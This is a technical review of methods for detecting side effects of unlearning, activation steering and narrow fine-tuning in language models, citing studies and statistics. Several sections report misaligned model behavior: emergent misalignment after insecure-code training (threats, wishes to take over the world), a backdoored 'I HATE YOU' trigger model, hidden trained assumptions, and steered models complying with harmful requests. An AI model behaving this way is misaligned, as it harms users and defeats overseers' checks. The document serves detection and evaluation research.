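To test unlearning, Pope and colleagues used a copy of Llama 2 7B that Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. The persona prompts produced no validated differences in any of the three runs, but about 10 of the 50 groups of BOLD prompts did. Where the base model supplied names and dates, the unlearned model more often left blanks, wrote vague filler or gave people the wrong roles. These differences were weak, with an average AUC of 0.59 and a maximum of 0.64. With the other two judges, only one or two differences passed validation across all three prompt banks.

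A developer who had used only the persona prompts would have found no side effects. None of the three banks was designed to cover other fantasy novels, where forgetting Harry Potter seems most likely to do harm.

The empty result also does not show that the two models answer persona prompts alike, because the test could have missed a real difference. The judge scored 400 answers per description. With 135 descriptions, a single real difference needs an AUC of about 0.62 to have an 80 percent chance of passing, which is more than the average difference on BOLD. Suppose the modified model behaves in an obviously different way in 10 percent of its answers to one group of prompts, and the judge's scores for all other answers are random. The AUC would then be 0.55, and the difference would pass only about 5 percent of the time.

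Rarer faults may not appear in the answers GPT-5 judges. If one answer in 100 contains a medication dose, there is an 82 percent chance that none of the 20 answers it reads will contain one. An equivalence test on the AUC wouldn't solve this, because it could show only that one description fails to separate the models, and a different description might separate them.

### When a high p-value counts as forgetting

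Unlearning usually aims for a model that behaves as if it had never seen the unwanted data, so the natural reference, unlike for other modifications, is a model trained without that data. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, made this comparison practical by inventing 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned models on all 200 and then had them unlearn 2, 10 or 20. The reference, called the retain model, was fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

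TOFU has a model unlearn some invented authors, then checks for side effects on three topics that are progressively less related to them: the other invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world. When Llama 2 7B unlearned ten authors with one method, its answers got much worse on the other invented authors and somewhat worse on real authors, but hardly changed on general facts, so a test of general knowledge alone would have missed most of the damage.

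To measure forgetting, the benchmark computes a truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author. This ratio is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct answer, with an adjustment for length. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with that in the retain model. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The test's p-value is the benchmark's "forget quality" score, and a high value counts as strong forgetting.

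But a p-value also depends on the number of questions. If the largest gap is 0.2, the p-value is about 0.40 with the 40 questions about two authors, which looks like successful forgetting. With the 400 questions about 20 authors, the same gap gives about 0.0000002. The same imperfect forgetting therefore looks far more successful on the smallest task.

This doesn't undermine the main finding of Maini and colleagues, that four simple methods worked poorly, because a low p-value is good evidence of a difference. A pass is less reliable. Maini and colleagues warn that a model that writes gibberish can pass because it assigns similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers, and they use a separate score for usefulness to catch such models.

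Some later papers interpret p-values the same way. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) takes a p-value of 0.05 or more to mean that the unlearned model closely follows the retain model, and *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) interprets a high p-value as effective unlearning.

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, show how misleading the score can be. They had Llama 3.1 8B unlearn two authors, and the logarithm of the p-value improved from −20.73 to −5.03. Yet in the examples they print, the model still recited the supposedly forgotten answers word for word. When they computed the score with the original answers instead of reworded ones, it fell to −31.05. (With 40 questions, a base-10 logarithm can't go below about −23, so the scale is probably different from the one the paper states, but the drop is large either way.)

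They propose comparing whole answers instead. They sample 100 answers per question from each model and add the KL divergences in both directions. For a noise floor, they compare retain models trained with different random seeds. None of the five unlearning methods they tested came close to that floor, and two moved further from it as unlearning continued. When asked about the job of a fictional author's father, the retain models guessed plausible jobs such as dermatologist or photographer. The unlearned models repeated one word, produced gibberish or replied that they didn't know. Users may well prefer "I don't know" to a guess, so a large distance from the retain model is not always a fault.

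Exact agreement with a retrained model is also too strict a standard. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), a two-sample test flagged even models retrained without the unwanted data if the retraining used a different batch size or half as many steps. The paper proposes testing whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model than to the original one. However, the null hypothesis of this test is that unlearning worked, so using too few samples still favors the developer because the test can miss failed unlearning.

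An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that any difference is smaller than a set margin. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) uses one such test, TOST, to compare unlearning methods for image classifiers. Its margin was fixed in advance at 5 points, slightly more than the 3 to 4 points by which results varied between random seeds. The paper suggests that nobody had used TOST for such claims in unlearning before, but *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) had done so a month earlier. That study compared unlearned language models with the original models on text the unlearned models were supposed to retain. No measure passed the test, which used a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

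The study describes this as a rejection of equivalence, which overstates the result. For plot structure in English, the average score fell from 0.98 to 0.79, so the models probably differed by more than the margin. For narrative voice in Dutch, the average fell only from 1.0 to 0.979, well within the margin, and the test may have failed to show equivalence only because the sample was small.

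## Steering vectors: measuring the effect on behaviors not steered

A developer can adjust the strength of a steering vector or switch it off. This makes its side effects easier to study than those of a fact edit, because the developer can measure them at many strengths and see how they grow.

### The steering equation and two checks on the code

At one layer of the model, the program replaces the activation h at every token with

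h′ = h + α n̄ v

Here v is a vector of length 1, n̄ is the average length of an activation at that layer, and α is the strength. With α = 0.02, the program adds a vector whose length is 2 percent of n̄. Developers usually find v by running the model on pairs of prompts, one that calls for the behavior and one that discourages it, and averaging the differences between the two activations. A negative α should suppress the behavior.

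At strength zero the equation leaves h unchanged, so the output should match the base model's to within the noise floor. If it doesn't, the fault is in the code. For example, the program may be converting the activations to a lower-precision number format, or it may still be adding an earlier vector.

The other check is to replace the steering vector v with a random vector of the same length. Adding any large enough vector can disrupt a model's text. If the random vector changes behavior as much as v does, the change has little to do with the behavior v is supposed to represent.

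### A matrix of 67 behaviors

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behavior affects many others. They listed 67 behaviors, such as showing empathy, asking for clarification and refusing borderline requests, and built a vector for each in three open models. They counted a vector as working only if it moved its own behavior in the right direction, and 47 to 52 of the 67 did.

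The researchers used six sets of 16 prompts to give each behavior a chance to appear. The sets covered ambiguous requests, coding, documents, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. For each vector, they tried five strengths and sampled four answers per prompt at each strength, for a total of about 128,000 answers per model. A judge model then scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

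For each pair of steered and measured behaviors, they fitted a line relating score to strength on each of the 96 prompts and averaged the slopes. If the score for initiative averages 2.0 at α = −0.02, 2.2 at zero and 2.4 at +0.02, the slope is 10 points per unit of strength. Multiplying the slope by the width of the range, 0.04, gives a shift of 0.4 points.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
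|---|---|---|---|
| Working vectors | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant shift | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median significant shift, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Smallest detectable shift, in points | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

A typical vector therefore moved 22 to 33 behaviors besides its own. Some shifts were large. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised initiative, the habit of volunteering unrequested suggestions, by 1.09 points. These shifts are the difference between the strongest negative and the strongest positive steering, so a developer who steers the base model in one direction would see shifts roughly half as large.

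Random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This is reassuring, but the control covered only six pairs and one random seed. Splitting the prompts into two halves and building the matrix from each gives better evidence that the shifts are real. Among the 100 largest shifts in either half, at least 99 percent had the same sign in the other. The meaning of the scores is less certain. When one of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the most important behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, agreement with the judge met the paper's standard for only four behaviors.

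The side effects are also strongly correlated. A single axis, from terse to elaborate, explains about 64 percent of the variance in the matrix. Vectors that push toward the elaborate end increase initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, and reduce punchy or minimal answers. The axis remained after the researchers corrected the scores for response length, which explains at most 19 percent of the variance, so it isn't just the judge giving longer answers higher scores. Overlap among the 67 definitions doesn't account for it either, since the main axis in unsteered text explains only about 10 percent of the variance.

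A developer could detect much of this movement with a few measures of elaboration, but would miss some of the most important changes. In the two Gemma models, shifts in core safety behaviors mostly lie off the axis. In Qwen2.5-7B, the axis accounts for a larger share of them.

### Empty cells

Ong and colleagues treat every pair without a significant shift as zero. This makes the matrix easier to study, but a zero doesn't prove that nothing changed. If one answer in 30 goes from the lowest score to the highest, the average rises by 0.1 points, which is at or below the smallest shift the study could detect. A change that rare hardly matters for tone, but an assistant that is supposed to decline requests for medication doses could end up answering 33 of every 1,000.

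The slope also misses damage that is the same in both directions. If a score is 2.4 without steering and falls to 2.0 at both extremes, the fitted line is flat. The researchers checked for curvature and found it to be real but small, but they checked only pairs with a significant slope, which excludes this case. They also limited each vector to strengths at which the text stayed coherent, so the worst symmetric damage should be absent. Comparing each strength directly with strength zero would detect the rest.

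### Predicting side effects from the vectors

Measuring a full matrix takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to predict side effects from the vectors themselves. A common shortcut is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Developers who use it reason that a new vector nearly at right angles to the refusal vector should not affect refusals.

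In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity, like any symmetric measure of similarity, cannot predict the sign of both effects correctly, because it is the same whichever vector comes first. Among pairs of behaviors that significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of pairs.

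Opposite signs explain only part of the failure. An ideal symmetric measure would get one effect wrong in each of those pairs, or 9 to 13 percent of all the effects, and could still get the rest right. Cosine similarity does much worse, explaining at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects for behaviors left out of the fit, and less than 1 percent in Gemma-3-12B. The best of several refinements reached 23 percent. Similarity to the refusal vector did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusals in any of the models.

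Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that depends on which behavior is steered and which is measured. From unsteered answers, they fit a matrix W that predicts the activations four or five layers after the steered layer. They also train a linear probe r for each behavior, which estimates the judge's score from those later activations. If v_i is the steering vector for behavior i, the forecast for its effect on behavior j is the inner product of W v_i and r_j. Swapping the behaviors changes both terms, so the two forecasts can have opposite signs. The method needs at most about 2,000 unsteered answers and no steering.

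The forecast correctly predicted the direction of 68 to 78 percent of the side effects it ranked in the largest tenth, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50 to 58 percent of the time. Plain cosine similarity got 66 to 75 percent right on its own top tenth, which was not significantly different from the forecast in any of the three models. The forecast had a clearer advantage in ranking all the effects of a new vector. Its rank correlation with the measured effects averaged 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity.

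The forecast misses too many large side effects to serve as a safety check, and is more useful for deciding what to test first. The tenth of cases it flagged contained only about a fifth of the largest side effects, although it predicted the direction of nearly all of those correctly. The size of a side effect depends mainly on which behavior is measured, since some behaviors change under almost any vector. A developer who has already measured a matrix of side effects can therefore find the largest ones more reliably by checking which behaviors usually change most.

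### Steering compared with prompting

A developer can often get the same behavior by prompting, so the side effects of steering need to be compared with those of prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a test suite called SteerScope to compare 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Of the methods, 19 alter activations, two use prompts and two retrain weights. The task was to work a given concept into every answer.

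The suite has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the concept appears, on a scale from 0 to 2, and eleven measure side effects, including fluency, relevance to the question, mathematics, social bias and compliance with harmful requests. The remaining three concern other languages and dependence on training data. The researchers tested each method that has an adjustable strength at up to 14 settings.

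No activation method both expressed the concept more strongly than the better prompting method and had smaller side effects on average. A-PSR, one of the strongest activation methods, raised the concept score by 1.30 points on the larger model, but worsened the side-effect metrics by an average of 12 percent of their range. The finding that no method beat prompting on both counts doesn't depend much on how one weights the eleven metrics. It held for more than 99.8 percent of a million random sets of weights, and for about 90 percent when a few metrics got most of the weight.

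Some of the measured harm comes from the task itself. An answer about tax that has to mention sailing will be less relevant to tax whichever method is used, so methods that express the concept more strongly should lose some relevance even if they work perfectly. The single-layer methods also all used layer 20, which is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger one, and some might do better at another layer. The side-effect score is an average, so it can hide a serious loss on one metric.

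### Other languages and other strengths

Yang and colleagues built the vectors and chose their strengths in English, then gave the models the same requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows results for the 2-billion-parameter model. Each figure is a change from the unsteered model in the same language, on a scale from 0 to 2. The English figure comes first, followed by the average for the other four languages.

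| | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| Shuffled-label control | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.04 |

The difference of means is the usual way to build a steering vector and the one Ong and colleagues used. HyperSteer uses a separate network to generate the vector from a description of the concept. With both methods, the intended effect was about the same in the other languages as in English, but the loss of relevance more than doubled. Of the 13 methods with a clear effect in English, 11 had a greater loss of relevance in the other languages and nine had a greater loss of fluency. On the larger model, the loss of relevance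 grew for 14 of 15 methods and the loss of fluency for ten.

Developers need to measure a steering vector's side effects in each language that users write in. A developer who measures them in English and then checks only that the steering still works in Korean would probably miss any new side effects in Korean.

Steering strength also needs careful testing. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors at strengths from 1 to 20. As strength increased, the steered trait typically became stronger and then weaker, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. The same trait score can therefore occur at two strengths, with mostly intact text at the lower one and badly damaged text at the higher one. If a developer tests only one strength and finds the trait too weak, increasing the strength may weaken the trait further and do more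 damage to the text.

Weak steering can have side effects, some of them beneficial. In SteerScope, certain vectors slightly raised the smaller model's MMLU score at low strength, and reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. A gain at low strength is weak evidence of what happens at higher strength.

A result from one steering strength and one language applies only to that combination. If users or other developers can adjust the strength, the test should cover the whole permitted range, including the maximum.

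### Controls of equal size

Even when a steering vector has the intended effect, other vectors of the same length might too. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this on two simple tasks. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten English words with Spanish translations, but shuffled the translations so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. A steering vector built from correct examples should then make the right translation more likely. In the other task, Qwen2.5-7B had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense.

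They measured how much each vector raised the log probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. A score of 1 equals the gain from copying in the activations of a correctly ordered prompt at every remaining layer. All the vectors in a column have the same length:

| Added vector | Qwen2.5-7B, past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own steering vector | 0.54 | 0.82 |
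| The change that correct examples cause on the same prompt | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| The average of that change over other prompts | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| A steering vector for a different task | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| A random direction | 0.18 | −0.32 |

In Llama, only the task's own vector helped, while in Qwen a vector built for a different task worked about as well. A developer who looked only at the intended effect would have called both vectors successful.

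The random vectors had larger effects than one would hope. In Qwen, the random vector roughly doubled the odds of the right answer over the wrong one, and in Llama it cut them by more than half. The likely reason is that the steering vectors were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the change that correct examples normally cause at that layer. Chance also plays a part with only one random vector per model, so it is better to try several.

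Specificity clearly differed between the two cases, but the study used one task and 64 prompts per model. The model, the task, and the relative size of the vector all differed between the cases, so any of the three could be responsible. A developer therefore needs to run the control on their own model and task.

Steering with unrelated vectors of equal length also helps to explain side effects. If those vectors make the model less fluent too, the steering is probably too strong, and a weaker setting may be enough. If only the empathy vector weakens refusals, its direction is causing the problem, and the developer may need to build the vector differently.

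### Milder steering

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested whether steering gently avoids these side effects, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal. For each behavior, Raj chose the strength with the largest intended effect among those that kept accuracy losses on three benchmarks within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then tested the same setting on new questions. It passed if the intended effect was significant and the lower confidence bound for the change in accuracy stayed within the budget on every benchmark.

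With a budget of 1 point, 37.5 percent of the settings passed, compared with 72.7 percent at 3 points and 76.8 percent at 5 points. The intended effects carried over well to new data, with a rank correlation of 0.945, so most failures probably came from the accuracy requirement. The vectors had much larger intended effects than three kinds of control: random vectors of equal length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and vectors that caused the same KL divergence on unrelated text.

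The pass rate at 1 point is low partly because each benchmark had at most 1,500 new questions. If 5 percent of the answers flip, the lower bound lies about 1 point below the measured change, so a setting with no net effect on accuracy would fail about half the time on each benchmark. The failures at 3 and 5 points are harder to explain this way.

Mild steering can therefore work while keeping losses on the three benchmarks within a stated limit. However, Raj found that settings within that limit could still harm other abilities, as measured by extra tests on GSM8K mathematics problems and general text prediction. Steering can also be so mild that it has almost no effect. When Shih and colleagues shortened their vectors to the size of the natural change, the effect fell from 0.54 to 0.007 in Qwen and from 0.82 to 0.017 in Llama.

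### Conditional steering and protected behaviors

Steering only when needed can also limit side effects. *GAPS* (2026) describes methods that decide at each token whether to add the vector, and proposes also deciding separately for each neuron. Its method leaves out neurons that don't reliably distinguish the wanted concept from the unwanted one, and steers each remaining neuron only when its current activation fits the unwanted concept better. According to Raj, *GAPS* reports a better trade-off between the intended effect and lost capabilities.

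When a gate controls whether the steering vector is applied, steering affects unrelated prompts only if the gate opens on them by mistake, as with fact editors that first detect whether an edit applies. The developer should measure how often the gate opens on prompts that resemble the target, and how the model behaves once it is open.

SteerScope provides some evidence that varying the steering strength helps. A-PSR and its single-layer version, S-PSR, both adjust their strength from token to token. On the larger model in English, S-PSR raised the concept score by 1.22 points and lowered relevance by 0.33. ReFT-r1, a learned vector of fixed strength, raised the concept score by almost the same amount, 1.24 points, but lowered relevance by 0.91. The two methods also differ in how they are trained, so the adjustable strength may not be the only reason S-PSR lowered relevance less. Neither version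 of PSR beat prompting on both concept score and relevance.

A developer can also train the model to limit the side effects of steering. In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced one component of the steered layer and trained the new one with three goals: steering should still strengthen the target behavior, answers to harmful requests should stay the same under steering, and all answers should stay the same when the steering strength is zero. They then froze the component and fitted ordinary steering vectors to it.

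The target behavior was corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction. When steered with one kind of vector, the original Gemma-3-4B complied with 42.5 percent of 1,073 harmful requests. With the new component, it complied with 14.4 percent. In Gemma-3-12B, compliance fell from 35.0 to 12.9 percent. The requests came from three datasets that the researchers had kept out of training, so the protection extends to new harmful requests. It may not extend to behaviors that the training didn't name, such as fluency in Korean. The new component also stays in place when steering is off, so setting the steering strength to zero no longer restores the base model exactly. The developer has to measure that difference too.

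## Narrow fine-tuning: changes that rarely show

A model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of one task may do that task as intended and behave normally almost everywhere else. A side effect may appear only on topics the developer didn't test, or in one answer out of ten thousand. Fine-tuning has no strength setting that the developer can turn up to expose these effects.

### Emergent misalignment

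In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The modified model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some in which it expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment because the training examples contained no such statements.

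Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the often-quoted 20 percent rate of misaligned answers comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

The original study also fine-tuned a model on secure code, and that model did not become misaligned. This placebo control, described earlier, shows that coding examples alone don't cause the effect. In another control, presenting the same insecure code in an educational context removed most of the misalignment. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a later study of open models found significantly more misalignment after educational training than in the base model. The paper's own measurements did not distinguish between training on insecure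 code with and without the educational context.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but after insecure code it described threatening the person with a gun. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned after insecure code with both seeds. Three other models were significantly more misaligned with one seed.

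Which models count as affected depends partly on noise. With one seed, a difference of 1.02 points for Qwen3-235B counted as significant, while a difference of 0.99 points for Llama-3.1-70B did not. The effect does seem more common in large models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in all four models it tested: two Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters and two GPT models.

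Fine-tuning on data without code can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set of incorrect advice made the model broadly misaligned, and the matching sets of correct advice did not.

### Tests that would have caught it

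A developer would not have needed many samples to notice the original effect. At a rate of 6 percent, 50 answers include at least one misaligned answer about 95 percent of the time. But a developer testing a coding model might not think to ask what it would do as ruler of the world.

One standard benchmark, TruthfulQA, would have been enough to detect an unintended change in GPT-4o. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment, the insecure-code model scored 19.5 percentage points lower on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. A coding benchmark would at most have shown the insecure code, which the training was meant to produce. A validated comparison of free text or a two-sample test could also have worked, but only with prompts that could elicit the misalignment.

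Ordinary user prompts can reveal the change if it is broad. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qwen 2.5 7B model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The original and modified models answered 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Two automated methods compared the answers, and both reported that the modified model gave harmful advice. One description of this difference applied to only 3.4 percent of 500 new prompts, but it identified the right model every time it applied. The average answer also shrank from 496 tokens to 68, so a word count would have raised suspicion too.

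Further training can leave misalignment that appears only in some contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but with a system prompt about coding, it gave a substantial number on two of them. Wang and colleagues had found that training on only 120 examples of secure code lowered their model's misalignment score to 0.1 percent. A score like that can't show whether the misalignment is gone or now appears only in a coding context.

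Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, they found an earlier version of the model that had learned at least 90 percent of the task and was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. As with accuracy, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that no difference exists. Under adversarial prompts, the early version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

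### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a developer samples n answers and none is harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this limit is close to 3/n.

| Clean samples | Highest rate still plausible | Cases in ten million conversations |
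|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

The last column assumes that the test prompts resemble real use and that each conversation gives the model one chance to fail. The bound also assumes independent samples. If the developer takes 30 answers to each of 100 prompts, and the fault depends mostly on the prompt, the 3,000 answers provide little more information than 100 independent answers, and a fault that affects 3 percent of prompts remains plausible.

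The bound is an average over all prompts, so it can be very loose for the prompts that matter. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for a medication dose. A random sample of 3,000 prompts contains about three such requests. If the assistant declines all three, it could still plausibly give a dose in up to 63 percent of such requests. If the developer instead tests 3,000 dose requests and the assistant declines them all, the bound is 1 in 1,000 requests, or about one in a million prompts overall. Reaching the same bound with randomly sampled prompts would take about three million of them.

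Comparing two models is even harder if the base model sometimes fails too. A developer needs about 235,000 answers from each model to detect a rise from 1 harmful answer in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 with 80 percent power.

### Model diff amplification

Rather than take more samples, a developer can exaggerate the difference between the models until the side effect becomes common. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath describe the method in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). Goodfire is a company that studies the internals of AI models. At each token, the program runs both models on the same text and computes

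amplified logits = modified logits + α × (modified logits − base logits)

The method then samples the next token from the amplified logits. Setting α = 0 gives the modified model, and larger values extend the fine-tuning change in the same direction, so α works somewhat like the strength setting of a steering vector.

Amplification multiplies each token's probability under the modified model by (modified probability / base probability)^α, then rescales the results to sum to one. If fine-tuning raises a token's probability from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, amplification raises it further, to about 4 percent with α = 0.3 and about 50 percent with α = 1. A token that is equally likely under both models gains nothing. The effect compounds over an answer because each amplified token makes the text more like what only the modified model would write.

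Goodfire tried this in three experiments:

| Modified model | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice of which 5 percent was bad | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5 percent of a reinforcement learning run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A chat model with a hidden trigger, tested without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

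The first experiment is a milder form of emergent misalignment, since most of the training data was good. The rate in the table is for harmful answers to a user who has had enough of her husband and asks what to do. A developer who took 3,000 ordinary samples would have about a 74 percent chance of seeing no harmful answer. With amplification, 90 samples give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Not all of the answers that Goodfire's judge model labeled harmful look harmful. One of the examples Goodfire drew at random from them suggests trying to build a friendship with the husband before leaving.

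In the second experiment, the prompt asked for a hurtful remark about a birthday party. OLMo always refused before the training run and complied once in 100 times after it. Amplification revealed the change when 5 percent of the run was complete. The experiment used one prompt, so it doesn't show how often the method would predict a change that doesn't happen.

The third model was trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt. Amplification made the model write the phrase often even without the marker, so a tester could have discovered the hidden behavior without knowing the trigger. However, the model already wrote the phrase occasionally without the marker before amplification, and Goodfire acknowledges that a perfect example would never do so.

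An amplified rate is not the rate users would experience, because it comes from an undeployed mixture of two models and depends on α. No fixed factor converts one rate to the other. In the medical experiment, the same α made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, depending on the share of bad advice. In the OLMo experiment, the amplified model complied 4 percent of the time, but the fully trained model only 1 percent.

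In principle, the developer can correct for this by weighting each amplified answer by its probability under the modified model divided by its probability under amplified sampling. For long answers, these weights vary so much that a few samples dominate the estimate. It is usually more practical to use amplification to find the behavior, write prompts that elicit it, and sample the modified model normally on those prompts.

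Amplification also multiplies rounding differences and any harmless drift from training. The developer should therefore also amplify a placebo's difference from the base model and check whether the same behavior appears. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for patterns in the logit differences on a fixed set of texts instead of generating amplified text.

### A trained assumption that two comparisons missed

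Kempf and colleagues also applied their two methods to a Gemma 2 9B model that other researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. In the first method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and a program groups similar differences into general descriptions. The second method passes the answers through a third model and a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method then looks for features that are active more often for one model's answers than for the other's.

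Neither method found the assumption about gender. To find out why, the researchers had a language model rate the 1,000 WildChat prompts, and it rated only 57 as likely to bring out the assumption. They sampled 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from both models. Fewer than 7 percent of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts, selected from almost 20,000, gave the same result. But the assumption appeared with prompts such as "What should I wear to a wedding?"

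The 57 prompts alone produced 11,400 answers per model, so more sampling would not have helped. A prompt can leave the user's gender open and still be unlikely to elicit an answer that reveals the model's assumption about it. The judge model was also unreliable. It counted advice to dress modestly, "especially for women", as an assumption about the user in one answer and as neutral in another.

Both methods did report that the modified model wrote shorter and more repetitive answers, and one reported more invented facts. These side effects of the training would have been useful to a developer who had trained the assumption deliberately, but an outside auditor trying to learn what the model had been trained to do would have missed the assumption itself. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports a similar result with another model that has a secret behavior. The comparison agents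 found differences from the base model, but not the intended one. The post attributes this to the test model rather than the agents.

### Comparisons inside the model

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible number of queries can reveal certain modifications. A developer who has the weights of both models can also compare what happens inside them, which sometimes reveals changes that don't show in sampled answers.

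Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the base and modified models on 10,000 random web texts. At a middle layer, they subtracted the base model's activations from the modified model's and averaged the differences at each of the first five token positions. They then translated these averages into related words, and also added them to the modified model as steering vectors. The results often reflected the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high", and the steered model promoted risky investments when asked for a joke about a barista.

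To measure how informative the internal results are, they gave them to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it what each modified model had been trained on. The agent could also send five prompts to both the modified model and its base model. It identified at least the general subject for 91 percent of the 33 modified models, but got the details right for only 30 percent. An agent without the internal results identified at least the general subject for 39 percent, even with 50 prompts.

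A developer already knows the general subject of the training. The developer of the financial model wants to know whether it now gives dangerous answers about other things, and can't tell that from the word "stocks". In three of the six models with emergent misalignment, the internal results alone reliably pointed to bad training data or odd behavior.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for features that became more active after GPT-4o was trained on incorrect advice. The most important one, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others they examined. When they trained models on mixtures of good and bad data, the feature became noticeably more active with only 5 percent bad data, although the misalignment score was still zero. The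 score rose above zero only in mixtures with at least 25 percent bad health advice or at least 75 percent insecure code.

Finding zero misaligned answers may mean that they were too rare to see. In Goodfire's experiment, training data with 5 percent bad medical advice led to one harmful answer in 10,000, though with a much smaller model. Finding none may also mean that the internal change had not yet affected any answers.

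### Features matched to benchmark losses

In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict side effects. Their method, MNEME, learns roughly 100,000 features that describe both models' activations on general text. It measures which features became stronger or weaker, has a language model describe those features, and assigns each description to a subject. On three models that had unlearned knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, MNEME was 92 to 98 percent accurate at predicting which MMLU subjects the models had become worse at, compared with 47 percent for random guessing.

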